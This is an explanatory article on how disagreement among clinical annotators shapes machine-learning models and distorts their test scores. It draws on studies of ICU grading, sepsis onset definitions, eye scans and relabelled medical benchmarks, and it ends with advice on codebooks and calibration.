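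Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation*, found an exception to the rule that systematic errors are worse than random ones. Their models outlined the parotid gland, a salivary gland that doctors try to spare during radiotherapy. The researchers added errors to between 0% and 100% of 100 good training outlines. They made systematic errors by stretching the outline 1 cm sideways, always outwards, and random errors by stretching or shrinking it in a random direction.

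When fewer than half of the outlines had added errors, random errors did more harm than systematic ones. When more than half did, systematic errors did more harm, and the models reproduced the stretched shape more rigidly. The majority effect in the X-ray example would explain the reversal. While only a minority of outlines include the extra strip beside the gland, the model's output for the strip stays below 0.5, and the model leaves the strip out. Once most outlines include the strip, the model includes it too.

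The formula does not explain why random errors were worse at first. One hundred outlines may have been too few for the mistakes to cancel out, and the gap was small. With 30% of outlines spoiled, the models' median overlap with the clean outlines was 0.872 for both kinds of error. So a systematic error in a minority of labels can be fairly harmless, but only if the other labels cover the same kind of record correctly.

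### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Deliberate errors are simpler than real disagreements, which Sylolypavan and colleagues studied using 60 intensive-care records that 11 Glasgow consultants had each graded from A to E. They trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, using the same patients, the same six values per record and the same training method, so only the labels differed.

The main models were random forests. A decision tree sorts a record using a series of questions, such as whether the oxygen supplied is above a certain level, and a random forest combines the answers of many trees. Three other kinds of model gave comparable results, which suggests the choice of method was not the main source of the differences.

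The researchers then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an intensive-care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. They chose the Bern data over a dataset from Boston because Bern's patients seemed a better match for Glasgow's. Among the Glasgow records, 40% involved adrenaline or noradrenaline, compared with 31.5% of the Bern admissions and only 5.9% of the Boston admissions.

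The models often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, with a mean of 0.255. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for patients about to be discharged and 0.267 for those about to die. Sylolypavan and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians agree more about impending death than about discharge. Agreement was also higher for dying patients when they used five hours of readings per patient, but they warn that the consultants had used grade E too rarely to support firm conclusions. Four of the 11 models gave an E to fewer than 20 of the 1,300 dying patients, and one gave it to none.

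The effect on individual decisions is easier to see among the 1,300 patients who were about to leave the unit. The model trained on consultant C4's labels gave an A to 1,070 of them, and the model trained on C10's labels gave an A to 156. If a hospital used grade A to suggest who might be ready to leave, the software would suggest 82% of these patients if trained on C4's labels and 12% if trained on C10's.

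Some of this disagreement probably comes from the small amount of data rather than from the consultants, because a model trained on 60 records can change noticeably when a few labels change. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to train several models on one consultant's labels for different sets of patients and measure how much those models disagreed. They report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement behind the mean kappa of 0.255 comes from differences of opinion and how much from unstable training.

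### Consistent but different

Sylolypavan and colleagues call a consultant's labels "learnable" if a model can reproduce them. They split the 60 records into five parts, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth against the same consultant's grades, and repeated this until every part had been tested. They used a form of F1 score that equals the share of labels the model reproduced when each record has exactly one label. Scores ranged from 0.50 (30 of 60 records) to 0.77 (46 of 60, for consultant C8).

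High learnability suggests that a consultant follows a fairly simple, stable rule, but the rule may still be wrong. For example, a consultant who gave every patient grade A would have a perfect learnability score.

C2 and C8 both had learnable labels, but used the scale very differently.

| Grade | C2's 60 labels | C8's 60 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A (relatively stable) | 33 | 24 |
| B | 12 | 10 |
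| C | 2 | 22 |
| D | 7 | 3 |
| E (severely unstable) | 6 | 1 |

The two resulting models had a kappa of only 0.27 on the Bern records, hardly above the average for all pairs. This is what the argument about definitions predicts. C8 puts many patients whom C2 places elsewhere in the middle of the scale, and each model learned its own consultant's boundaries, though neither set of labels is especially erratic. The models also relied on different values. For grade A, the amount of oxygen supplied mattered most in C2's model and the dose of noradrenaline in C4's. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be clinically useful, and that methods for cleaning up labels could destroy them.

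This is the study's strongest finding because slips cannot easily explain it. But it rests on few examples, since C8's model was trained on only one example labelled E.

### Testing the selective vote

A common way to deal with disagreement is to give each record the label most annotators chose. When Sylolypavan and colleagues did this with all 11 consultants, the resulting model had an F1 of 0.254 on the Bern records. When they took the majority vote of only the three consultants with the most learnable labels, the F1 was 0.438. They conclude that teams should check learnability before seeking a consensus.

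Sylolypavan and colleagues' own tables give several reasons to doubt this apparently large improvement. On this test the F1 score is again the share of right answers. Half the patients left the unit alive, so software that always answers A would score 0.500, which is higher than the selective vote scored.

| Model | Learnability (records reproduced out of 60) | Discharges graded A (of 1,300) | Deaths graded E (of 1,300) | Share right |
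|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 43 | 1,064 | 239 | 0.501 |
| C4 | 42 | 1,070 | 34 | 0.425 |
| C8 | 46 | 970 | 7 | 0.376 |
| C3 | 37 | 967 | 19 | 0.379 |
| C10 | 39 | 156 | 320 | 0.183 |
| Always answer A | – | 1,300 | 0 | 0.500 |

C2, C4 and C8 were the three voters. The models trained on each voter's labels averaged 0.434, so combining the labels gained almost nothing over picking one of the three voters at random, and C2's labels alone did better. The choice of voters also depended on a small difference, since C4 qualified with 42 reproduced records and C10 did not with 39.

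The scoring also favoured consultants who used A freely, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their judgement. Only an A counted as right for a patient about to be discharged, and only an E for a patient about to die. A model that gave a B to someone who left the unit within the hour scored no better than one that gave an E, although clinicians would hardly see those as equal mistakes.

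A vote among all 11 consultants works against that advantage. Suppose four of them grade a patient A, five B and two C. The winning label is B, and the model learns to answer B for similar patients even though more than a third of the consultants saw an A. The results of a second test fit this explanation. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared decision trees trained on the two sets of votes, using records of 1,064 Bern patients. The tree from the full vote recognised 71 discharges and 131 deaths, while the tree from the selective vote recognised 287 and 127. The trees differed almost entirely in how often they answered A. The selective tree also got as many discharges and deaths right as the tree trained on C2's labels alone, so the other two voters may have contributed very little.

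In the second test, the researchers could also change the scoring. They averaged each model's grades over the patient's last five hours, giving later grades more weight. Under "extreme" cut-offs, only an average of exactly A counted as discharge, and only an average worse than D counted as death. Under "neutral" cut-offs, an average from A to C counted as discharge and one from D to E as death.

| Scoring | Vote of all 11 consultants | Vote of the three most learnable |
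|---|---|---|
| Last hour only, A or E required | 202 of 1,064 (19%) | 414 (39%) |
| Five hours, extreme cut-offs | 187 (18%) | 374 (35%) |
| Five hours, neutral cut-offs | 473 (44%) | 480 (45%) |

Under neutral cut-offs, the selective vote's lead shrank from more than 180 patients to seven. The ranking of the consultants also changed. C11, whose labels were the least learnable, had the best model, with 551 correct answers, while C4 and C8 had the two worst. Across all 11 consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance went from 0.51 on the original test to −0.51 on this one.

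Sylolypavan and colleagues use the modest correlation of 0.51 to argue that there may be no "super expert" whose labels are always best. This weakens the case for the selective vote, which makes sense only if learnability predicts performance elsewhere. Checking whether annotators are consistent is sensible, but the study does not show that excluding the less consistent ones produces better models. It does show that the choice of voting annotators and the way the test counts near misses can matter more than any improvement in the labels. The researchers call for a larger study with more balanced grades.

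### When sepsis begins

The Glasgow consultants disagreed, but their rules were unwritten, so nobody could inspect them. For sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by infection, teams write the competing definitions as computer code, so researchers can swap one for another and see what changes.

Many hospitals and researchers use a definition from 2016 called Sepsis-3. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. It does not state when sepsis starts, but software that gives early warnings needs a start time. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three interpretations used in the literature. They define the start of sepsis as when the SOFA score rises, when doctors suspect infection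 (judged by when they take blood cultures or start antibiotics), or the earlier of the two.

Suppose doctors order blood cultures for a patient at 10:00, and the patient's SOFA score rises at 16:00. A model meant to raise an alarm during the six hours before sepsis starts should do so at 05:00 if the start is when doctors suspected infection, but not if it is when the SOFA score rose. The same readings at 05:00 therefore get opposite labels under the two definitions.

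Cohen and colleagues used intensive care records from Boston, which contained between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the interpretation and related settings. Under each interpretation, they trained gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), a neural network for sequences, and a survival model, which estimates the risk of an event over time. They scored each model with the AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

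| Sepsis starts when | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score rises | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Changing the interpretation moved a model's score by up to about six points, while changing the model under one interpretation moved the score by up to about five. The weakest model under the easiest interpretation (0.844) beat the strongest model under the hardest (0.829), so a reader who found those two scores in separate papers would pick the weaker model.

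Much of the gap came from differences in which patients were included, rather than in the labelled hour of onset. Cohen and colleagues had excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of arrival, which removed different patients under each interpretation. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three, the neural network's score under the "suspected infection" interpretation fell from 0.856 to 0.805, only 0.012 above its score under the "earlier of the two". For boosted trees, a gap of 0.022 remained. The choice of definition therefore affects a model partly by changing which patients it is trained on, which is harder to notice than a changed label.

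The definition on which a model scores highest is not necessarily the best one. Cohen and colleagues consider the rise in the SOFA score the most clinically meaningful starting point, but "suspected infection" was easier to predict. This may be because that label records what doctors did, and a model may pick up signs that they are already worried.

The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* found that published models define sepsis in different ways. It notes that the choice of definition affects how many patients are counted as having sepsis and how hard it is to predict. It contrasts sepsis with death in hospital, which is normally defined the same way everywhere even though its rate varies from place to place.

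A model trained on one definition can still perform well under another. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a widely sold model on their own hospitals' records using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits and scored it under three definitions.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
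|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in training) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 (US hospital quality reporting) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (US public health surveillance) | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column summarises the share of the model's alarms that are correct across different thresholds. Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of this column. But a random ranking would score about 0.03 for Sepsis-3 and 0.01 for SEP-1, because SEP-1 cases are rarer. Relative to chance, the model did better on SEP-1, as it did on AUROC. SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs together with organ failure, which are probably easier to detect in the readings the model uses. The definition used in training shapes what a model learns, but does not guarantee that the model will match that definition best.

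### A model that did not simply copy its graders

Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of copying more directly in *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*. Age-related macular degeneration can destroy patches of the retina, and they trained a model to detect an advanced form of this damage in eye scans. Three graders at the Hadassah medical centre in Jerusalem labelled 3,883 three-dimensional scans for training. A separate set of 964 scans came from clinics in Texas, and a reading laboratory in the United States labelled them.

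The researchers then asked the Hadassah graders to label 200 of the Texas scans as well, so that they could compare the two groups.

| Comparison on the 200 scans | Fleiss' kappa | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two grader groups with each other | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Model with one grader group | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Model with the other group | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
| All three together | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.70 |

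The model agreed about equally with the Hadassah graders and the American group, and a little less than the two groups agreed with each other. If it had simply copied the Hadassah graders, it should have agreed with them much more than with the American group. Avram and colleagues see the similar agreement with both groups as a sign that the model would generalise well.

The result is consistent with random labelling errors. Both groups applied the same published definition, which requires three overlapping signs and sets a minimum width of 250 micrometres for two of them. Much of their disagreement may therefore have come from judgement on borderline scans, and training a model on thousands of labels could average out many of those differences. The Glasgow consultants had only a loosely worded scale, and each model was trained on one consultant's labels. A model reproduces what its annotators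 do consistently, whether that is applying a shared definition or one consultant's preference for grade C, and tends to lose their erratic choices.

There are other explanations. The model was tested on scans from different clinics, with different settings and a different mix of patients, and its AUROC was 0.88 on the Texas set, compared with 0.97 on held-out Hadassah scans. Mistakes caused by unfamiliar scans would lower its agreement with both groups and could hide closer agreement with its own graders. The confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out a moderate difference. A stronger test would train a separate model on each group's labels for the same scans, as Sylolypavan and colleagues did with their consultants, but with thousands of scans instead of 60 records.

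## How a disputed label undermines a model's test results

Avram and colleagues could compare their eye-scan model with two groups of graders because an American laboratory had labelled the test scans independently. Most teams use one group of annotators and one codebook for both training and test records, so a dispute about what "pneumonia" means affects both sets of labels. A published accuracy of 90% then means that the model matched 90% of the test labels, whose meaning is uncertain.

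### The score a perfect model would get

Suppose a label is either yes or no, and the reference standard is right for 90% of the test records. A model that is always right will differ from the reference on the other 10%, so it will score 90%, and its correct answers on those records will count as errors.

A model that is right 95% of the time can match the reference in two ways. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of records, if their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, and with only two labels, two wrong answers are the same answer. The model therefore scores 86%. For a model with real accuracy *a* and a reference with accuracy *r*,

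expected score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.90, the formula simplifies to 0.10 + 0.80*a*. Two models with true accuracies of 85% and 95% would score 78% and 86%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, which makes it harder to detect with a small test set.

Assuming that a reference is right 90% of the time is not pessimistic. Two physicians who were each right 87% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 23% of records, roughly as often as the HealthBench physicians did.

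Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether language models can work out medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce those labels. The researchers had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute each score without seeing the old label, and kept the answer when enough copies agreed. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. Of these 887 questions, 286 either had a new label that differed from the old one by more than the test's 5% tolerance or were marked as unanswerable from the notes.

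A model that matched every new label would match only about 68% of the old ones. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, which is around that limit. The same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels.

The new labels have faults too. Physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most contested questions themselves, and their answers matched the new label on 74% and the old one on 20%. A language model produced the new labels and may have made some of the same mistakes as the models under test, which would raise their scores.

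### When the model and the labels share mistakes

The formula assumes that the model and the reference make unrelated mistakes. A model trained on labels from the same codebook will probably repeat some of the codebook's mistakes, and the test will count them as correct. The table gives the possible scores when the reference is right 90% of the time.

| Model's real accuracy | Score if mistakes never coincide | Score if mistakes are unrelated | Score if mistakes coincide as often as possible |
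|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |

The last column reverses the order of the models. The model that copies every mistake in the reference labels scores 100%, ten points more than the model that makes no mistakes.

The old definition of "pneumonia" gave 15% of the X-ray reports a label that is wrong under the new definition. If the test labels also follow the old definition, a model that has learned it perfectly scores 100%, though only 85% of its labels are correct under the new definition.

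Re-labelling part of the data can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the team re-labels a random 40% of both the training and the test reports. The model still gives the old answer for every disputed report, which matches 60% of their test labels, so it scores 94%. The team then continues until it has re-labelled 60% of each set. The model now gives the new answer for every disputed report, which again matches 60% of their test labels. Its score is still 94%, although its real accuracy has risen from 85% to 100%.

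The best measurement of this inflation comes from outside the clinic. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid online workers to label 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt with a codebook of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels the workers chose without suggestions, and 0.79 when scored against labels they chose after seeing GPT-4's as suggestions.

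The suggestions may have helped some workers notice things they would have missed, and the researchers had no independent correct labels to check this against. But the open model Llama's score rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw Llama's suggestions instead. The two models' labels agreed only moderately, with an F1 of 0.62, so the workers probably adopted much of what they were shown. Clinicians might defer less, but the study did not include any.

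*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, describes how a model can appear accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces a historical bias in their diagnoses. If doctors have long missed a disease in that group, the records used for testing will omit it too, and a model that misses the disease will be scored as correct.

### One detector, three scores

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, show how much a score can change when only the reference labels change. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, split them into sections, and asked medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers whether each section contained a factual error.

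The analysis covered 1,741 sections that made some claim. Any two annotators gave the same label to a section about 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 because nearly all the labels were "no error". The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. For answers judged as a whole, alpha was 0.16.

Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, and sent 834 sections to adjudicators. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, GPT-5 alone had flagged 389, and 43 came from smaller checks. One group of adjudicators, made up of general practitioners, found errors in 692 sections. The other group, made up of fact-checkers who had to find published evidence, found errors in 596.

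The adjudicators also disagreed with one another. Two general practitioners reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Agreement across the two groups was 73%. The sections were deliberately hard ones, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

The researchers then scored GPT-5's original flags against three versions of the reference. Precision is the share of GPT-5's flags that match errors in the reference, and recall is the share of errors in the reference that GPT-5 flagged.

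| How the reference was built | Sections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% | 4% |
| Those sections plus the general practitioners' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| Those sections plus the fact-checkers' decisions | 1,688 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

GPT-5's flags were the same under every reference. Nearly all of them counted as false alarms under the first, because the annotators had unanimously passed those sections, but the adjudicators later upheld about nine in ten. A hospital that relied on the first row would reject the detector, while one that relied on the last might well use it to screen chatbot answers.

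The two higher scores are probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's flags helped decide which sections went to adjudication and the adjudicators read its comments. In 8% of cases, general practitioners changed their decision from "no error" to "error" after reading comments from GPT-5 or the annotators. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same instructions, median precision fell to 82% against the general practitioners' reference and 81% against the fact-checkers', and recall fell to 67% and 74%. The resulting F1 scores are about 74% and 77%. These scores may be too low, since some of the apparent false alarms could be errors that no adjudicator had reviewed.

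### Where a model's errors fall

Developers may blame the labels if most of a model's errors are on cases that also divided the experts. Judging whether they are right requires comparing the share of errors that fall on disputed cases with the share of all cases that are disputed.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* (Rashid, White and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Reddit posts. Two experts labelled the emotional tone of each post positive, neutral or negative, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash, the best-scoring model without further training, made 52 errors on 150 test posts, and 29 of them (55.8%) were on posts the two experts had labelled differently.

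The two experts disagreed about the tone of 42% of the posts, and 29 of the model's 52 errors were on those posts. The model was wrong on 46% of the disputed posts and 26% of the undisputed ones. If it had been wrong on 26% of both groups, it would have made about 17 errors on the disputed posts instead of 29, so the dispute accounts for perhaps 12 of the 52 errors. Ambiguity does little to explain the 23 errors on posts whose tone both experts had read the same way.

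In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026), Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues tested four chatbots on a scale that anaesthetists use before surgery to describe how ill a patient is. They asked 228 anaesthetists in Denmark, England and India to grade 20 written cases, and took the most common grade for each case as the reference. They classed a case as weak or split if fewer than 55% of the anaesthetists chose that grade. The chatbots graded the same cases nine times each and matched the reference on 15 to 18 of the 20.

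| Test | Disputed cases | Model errors on disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy posts, Gemini 3 Flash | 63 of 150 (42%) | 29 of 52 (56%) |
| Further pregnancy posts, Gemini 3 Flash | 38 of 106 (36%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Further pregnancy posts, GPT-OSS | 38 of 106 (36%) | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| Anaesthesia grades, published summary | 7 of 20 (35%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Anaesthesia grades, counted case by case | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

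The anaesthesia study has two rows because its published summary does not match its case-by-case list of grades. In both rows, the errors fall on disputed cases about twice as often as they would by chance, but 10 or 13 errors are too few to estimate this precisely.

All six chatbot errors on disputed cases were grades that at least a third of the anaesthetists had also chosen. Three chatbots gave one patient grade IV, as did 35% of the anaesthetists, while 54% chose III. Three gave another patient grade II, as did 41% of the anaesthetists, while 54% chose III. Three chatbots also left the emergency marker off a case in which 62% of the anaesthetists had included it, which looks more like an ordinary mistake.

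Disputed cases can also hide a model's weaknesses. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if three in five experts support the majority label, another expert from the same population should match it about 60% of the time. Random guessing would match a yes-or-no label 50% of the time, so such cases hardly distinguish expert performance from chance.

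One study checked this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, using three other radiologists and four AI models. The table gives the results for one label, whether the image shows a support device such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
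| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model was five points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays, but 26 points behind on those that all five radiologists had found clear. The disputed cases could also make a comparison between models misleading. Across the findings, Gemini 2.5 did better than its successor, Gemini 3, on the disputed cases, but Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous ones.

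The expected accuracy applies to one more voter like the others, so Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they extend it to any classifier. A model that has learned the majority's usual view can do better. The average anaesthetist chose the most common grade for about 62% of the cases, and all four chatbots did so much more often. Rashid and colleagues also warn against treating the agreement between their experts as a ceiling on performance.

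### What a misread label invalidates

For most models, one misread label casts doubt on only some of the predictions, though Yao and colleagues suggest it might cast doubt on all of them. If software reports 18 findings separately, confusion over "pneumonia" doesn't change the test result for "fracture", although it will change an average over all 18. A misread label affects more results when the labels exclude one another. When the engineer in the speech-therapy example moved parents' answers from their original category into "other", the meaning of both categories changed, so the results for both became doubtful.

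Comparisons between scores from different versions of a dataset are among the first results to become unreliable. The maintainers of MedCalc-Bench released revised versions while Ye and colleagues were finishing their paper. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published for its models in early 2026, their results suggested that the company had used the original labels. A reader who compares an old score with one from the corrected labels could see a gain of 16 to 23 points even though the model has not changed.

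When several models are tested on the same labels, their ranking is more likely than their scores to hold if the labels change. In the sepsis study, the boosted trees ranked first and the survival model last under all three interpretations of when sepsis starts, even though every score changed. The ranking is less reliable if one model was trained on the disputed labels and another was not, because only the first scores higher by repeating the labels' mistakes.

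A disputed label can still support a narrower claim. The review *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses software that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. Experts' marks on an X-ray are an adequate reference if developers claim only that the software finds a dark area on that X-ray, but not if they claim that it detects the disease. Similarly, a model tested on whether a radiologist named pneumonia may still be good at finding reports that name it, even if it cannot tell who was ill.

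### Checks after a label turns out to be disputed

The easiest check is to score the model's existing answers under each definition of the label. Suppose a test set has 200 X-ray reports, of which 30 are disputed, and the model is right on 160 of the other 170. It answers "pneumonia" for 12 of the disputed reports. If the wider definition is right, all 30 are pneumonia and the model has 172 correct answers (86%). If the narrower one is right, none of them are and it has 178 (89%). The team can publish both figures and carry on. If the model had answered "pneumonia" for only two of the 30, the figures would be 81% and 94%, and the team would have to settle the definition before claiming anything.

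*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) rescored an experiment in which 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without advice from a model. The model had learned from the same public collection that supplied the test labels. By those labels, the advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and placed 23 of the 50 in an uncertain grade between healthy and diseased.

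| Treatment of the 23 uncertain X-rays | Odds of a right answer with advice, relative to without | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels kept for all 50 X-rays | 1.23 | Yes |
| Left out | 1.16 | No |
| Counted as healthy | 1.02 | No |
| Counted as diseased | 1.11 | No |

The gain measured against the public labels came mostly from the 23 uncertain X-rays. This does not prove that the public labels were wrong, because the new panel agreed poorly before discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale. Baltay and colleagues looked for signs that the model shared the public labels' mistakes and found none. They did show that the benefit depended on which experts supplied the reference labels.

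Some teams keep only the final consensus label as their reference, so they have no second reading to score against. They can still assume plausible error rates for the reference and recalculate the model's results. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, did this because its dataset no longer contained the two readers' separate answers. The researchers assumed that the reference had caught 95%, 97% or 99% of strokes, and made similar allowances for false alarms. This gives a range of possible results, but the simple form of the method assumes that the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, so it cannot detect mistakes they share.

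Reporting results by level of agreement requires several independent labels for each record. Elangovan and colleagues recommend publishing the number of cases at each level and the share that are positive, and they count an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion rather than as certainty. Results for the agreed cases should not replace the overall score. When Baltay and colleagues left out the uncertain X-rays, 21 of the remaining 27 showed disease, and the model scored 77.8%, the same as answering "diseased" every time.

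The team also has to trace which outputs depend on the disputed label. If it recorded codebook versions, it can find the affected records, then look for alarm thresholds and published figures based on them. For software already in use, the team can train one model on each definition of the label, run both on recent patients, and give clinicians a list of those for whom the results differ. A short list may need only a few corrections, but a long one is a reason to switch the output off until the team has chosen a definition.

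A model trained on disputed labels may need retraining even when its rescored results look reassuring, because those labels shaped its answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on the old MedCalc-Bench labels and one on the new. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered, while the other averaged 38.4%. On all 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, but the labels for that test came from the same process as the new training labels, so shared mistakes may have widened it. The physicians' answers are the more independent test, although the researchers had picked those 50 questions because the old and new labels differed most on them.

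## How teams settle meanings and combine the disagreement that remains

Finding out early that two people mean different things by "prompt" takes far less work than rescoring or retraining a model later. The clinicians and engineers on the speech-therapy projects found such differences by looking together at one spreadsheet row, one passage of transcript or one video clip, instead of explaining their terms to each other.

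### One clip, two readings

Yao and colleagues use the term "boundary object", which Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989, for something "plastic" enough for each profession to use in its own way and "robust" enough for both to recognise as the same thing. A video clip qualifies because the therapist can code it, the engineer can turn it into training data, and both accept that it shows the same child on the same afternoon.

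Suppose the therapist and the engineer in the invented prompting project watch a father hold up a ball and say nothing until his child names it. The therapist calls this an indirect prompt and remarks that the father has learned to wait. The engineer looks up the row, finds the label "prompt", and realises that software trained on this label cannot pick out fathers who wait like this. Within a minute or two, and without anyone having to explain class imbalance, they have found that the label merges indirect prompts with other prompts.

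But a clip can only reveal disagreements about what it shows. If the therapist and engineer had picked one in which a mother says the word and asks for it back, the therapist would have called it a direct prompt, the engineer would have found "prompt" again, and both might have thought they agreed. It therefore helps to choose at least one clip for each of the therapist's codes and to look at a few blank rows.

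Samples can also mislead when people use them as templates. One AI expert in the study fills in part of a dataset and sends it to colleagues, who complete the rest by following the sample. This saves time and fixes the format. However, the sample shows which labels its author chose but not why, so two people who follow it closely can still label an awkward record differently. Yao and colleagues conclude that boundary objects rarely suffice if specialists cannot interpret one another's terms, and that mock-ups and prototypes sometimes expose a mismatch better than data do. A sketch of the therapist's future screen, with a single "prompts" column, would probably have revealed the merger before anyone trained a model.

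Somebody also has to notice misunderstandings. Yao and colleagues give this job to the knowledge broker, a team member who knows both professions, often from an earlier joint project. A good broker can predict which words will cause trouble, spot a misunderstanding while it is still small, and restate the point in everyday language. For example, if the engineer says "residual class" and the therapist nods, the broker might ask which column a moment goes in when the parent answers for the child. The question uses no technical terms, and the answer lets both of them see the problem.

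Brokers are scarce, and a project that depends on one may stall when that person leaves. Their job also keeps changing as colleagues learn terms that once needed translating. Nobody else on the team can check the translation, so if the broker misunderstands what the therapist means by "indirect", the engineer will probably trust that mistake more than their own guess.

The interviews do not measure how much brokers help. To illustrate translation, Yao and colleagues quote an AI lead who learned only later how hard it had been for clinicians to identify the problem at the start. The quote is better evidence that teams need a translator than that brokers act as one.

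Their most practical advice is for the two sides to write a glossary together and keep updating it. A label needs more than a one-line definition. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a codebook with five fields for each label: an explanation, clear examples, similar cases that do not count, borderline cases that do count, and cases well outside the label. For "indirect prompt", a similar case that does not count might be a parent pausing because the phone rang.

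### From a draft codebook to a frozen one

No team can foresee every awkward record, so it makes sense to test a draft codebook on a small sample, a step researchers call calibration. Team members label the same records alone, then compare answers, discuss disagreements and revise the codebook. After a large revision they need new records, because they may agree on the old ones as a result of the discussion rather than the codebook. Once the codebook stops changing, the team freezes it and labels the remaining records.

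*FREA* (2026), a chemistry dataset, followed most of these steps. Two chemists labelled 50 proposed reactions under a draft guideline and settled the labels by discussion, which also led to changes in the guideline. They then labelled 759 other reactions independently under the final version. The dataset includes 41 of the first 50 reactions but rightly leaves them out of the agreement figures, because labels settled by discussion necessarily match.

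After several meetings, annotators share many small decisions that nobody wrote down, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the codebook is clear. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of automated investment advisers, checked for this. Its team repeated pilot rounds until agreement was stable, then gave the finished guideline to two people who had not helped to write it. On 30 dialogues, the newcomers reached agreement of 0.90 on one scale and 0.78 on the other, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. The sample is small, but the written rules seem to have been enough on their own. A clinical team has more reason to run this check, because the next hospital to use its codebook will have only the text.

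Calibration can also go on too long. A team that keeps revising the guideline and re-labelling will eventually get a good kappa, partly by luck and partly because everyone remembers the records. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows a way to avoid this. Two annotators judged 120 recorded tasks on three questions, and on one question they agreed on only 78 tasks (65%). They had decided in advance that a poor result would trigger one meeting and one new version of the guideline. After the meeting they re-labelled only the weak question, kept the original labels, and stopped. Agreement rose to 89 tasks (74%). Memory may explain part of this modest gain, because they judged the same tasks both times.

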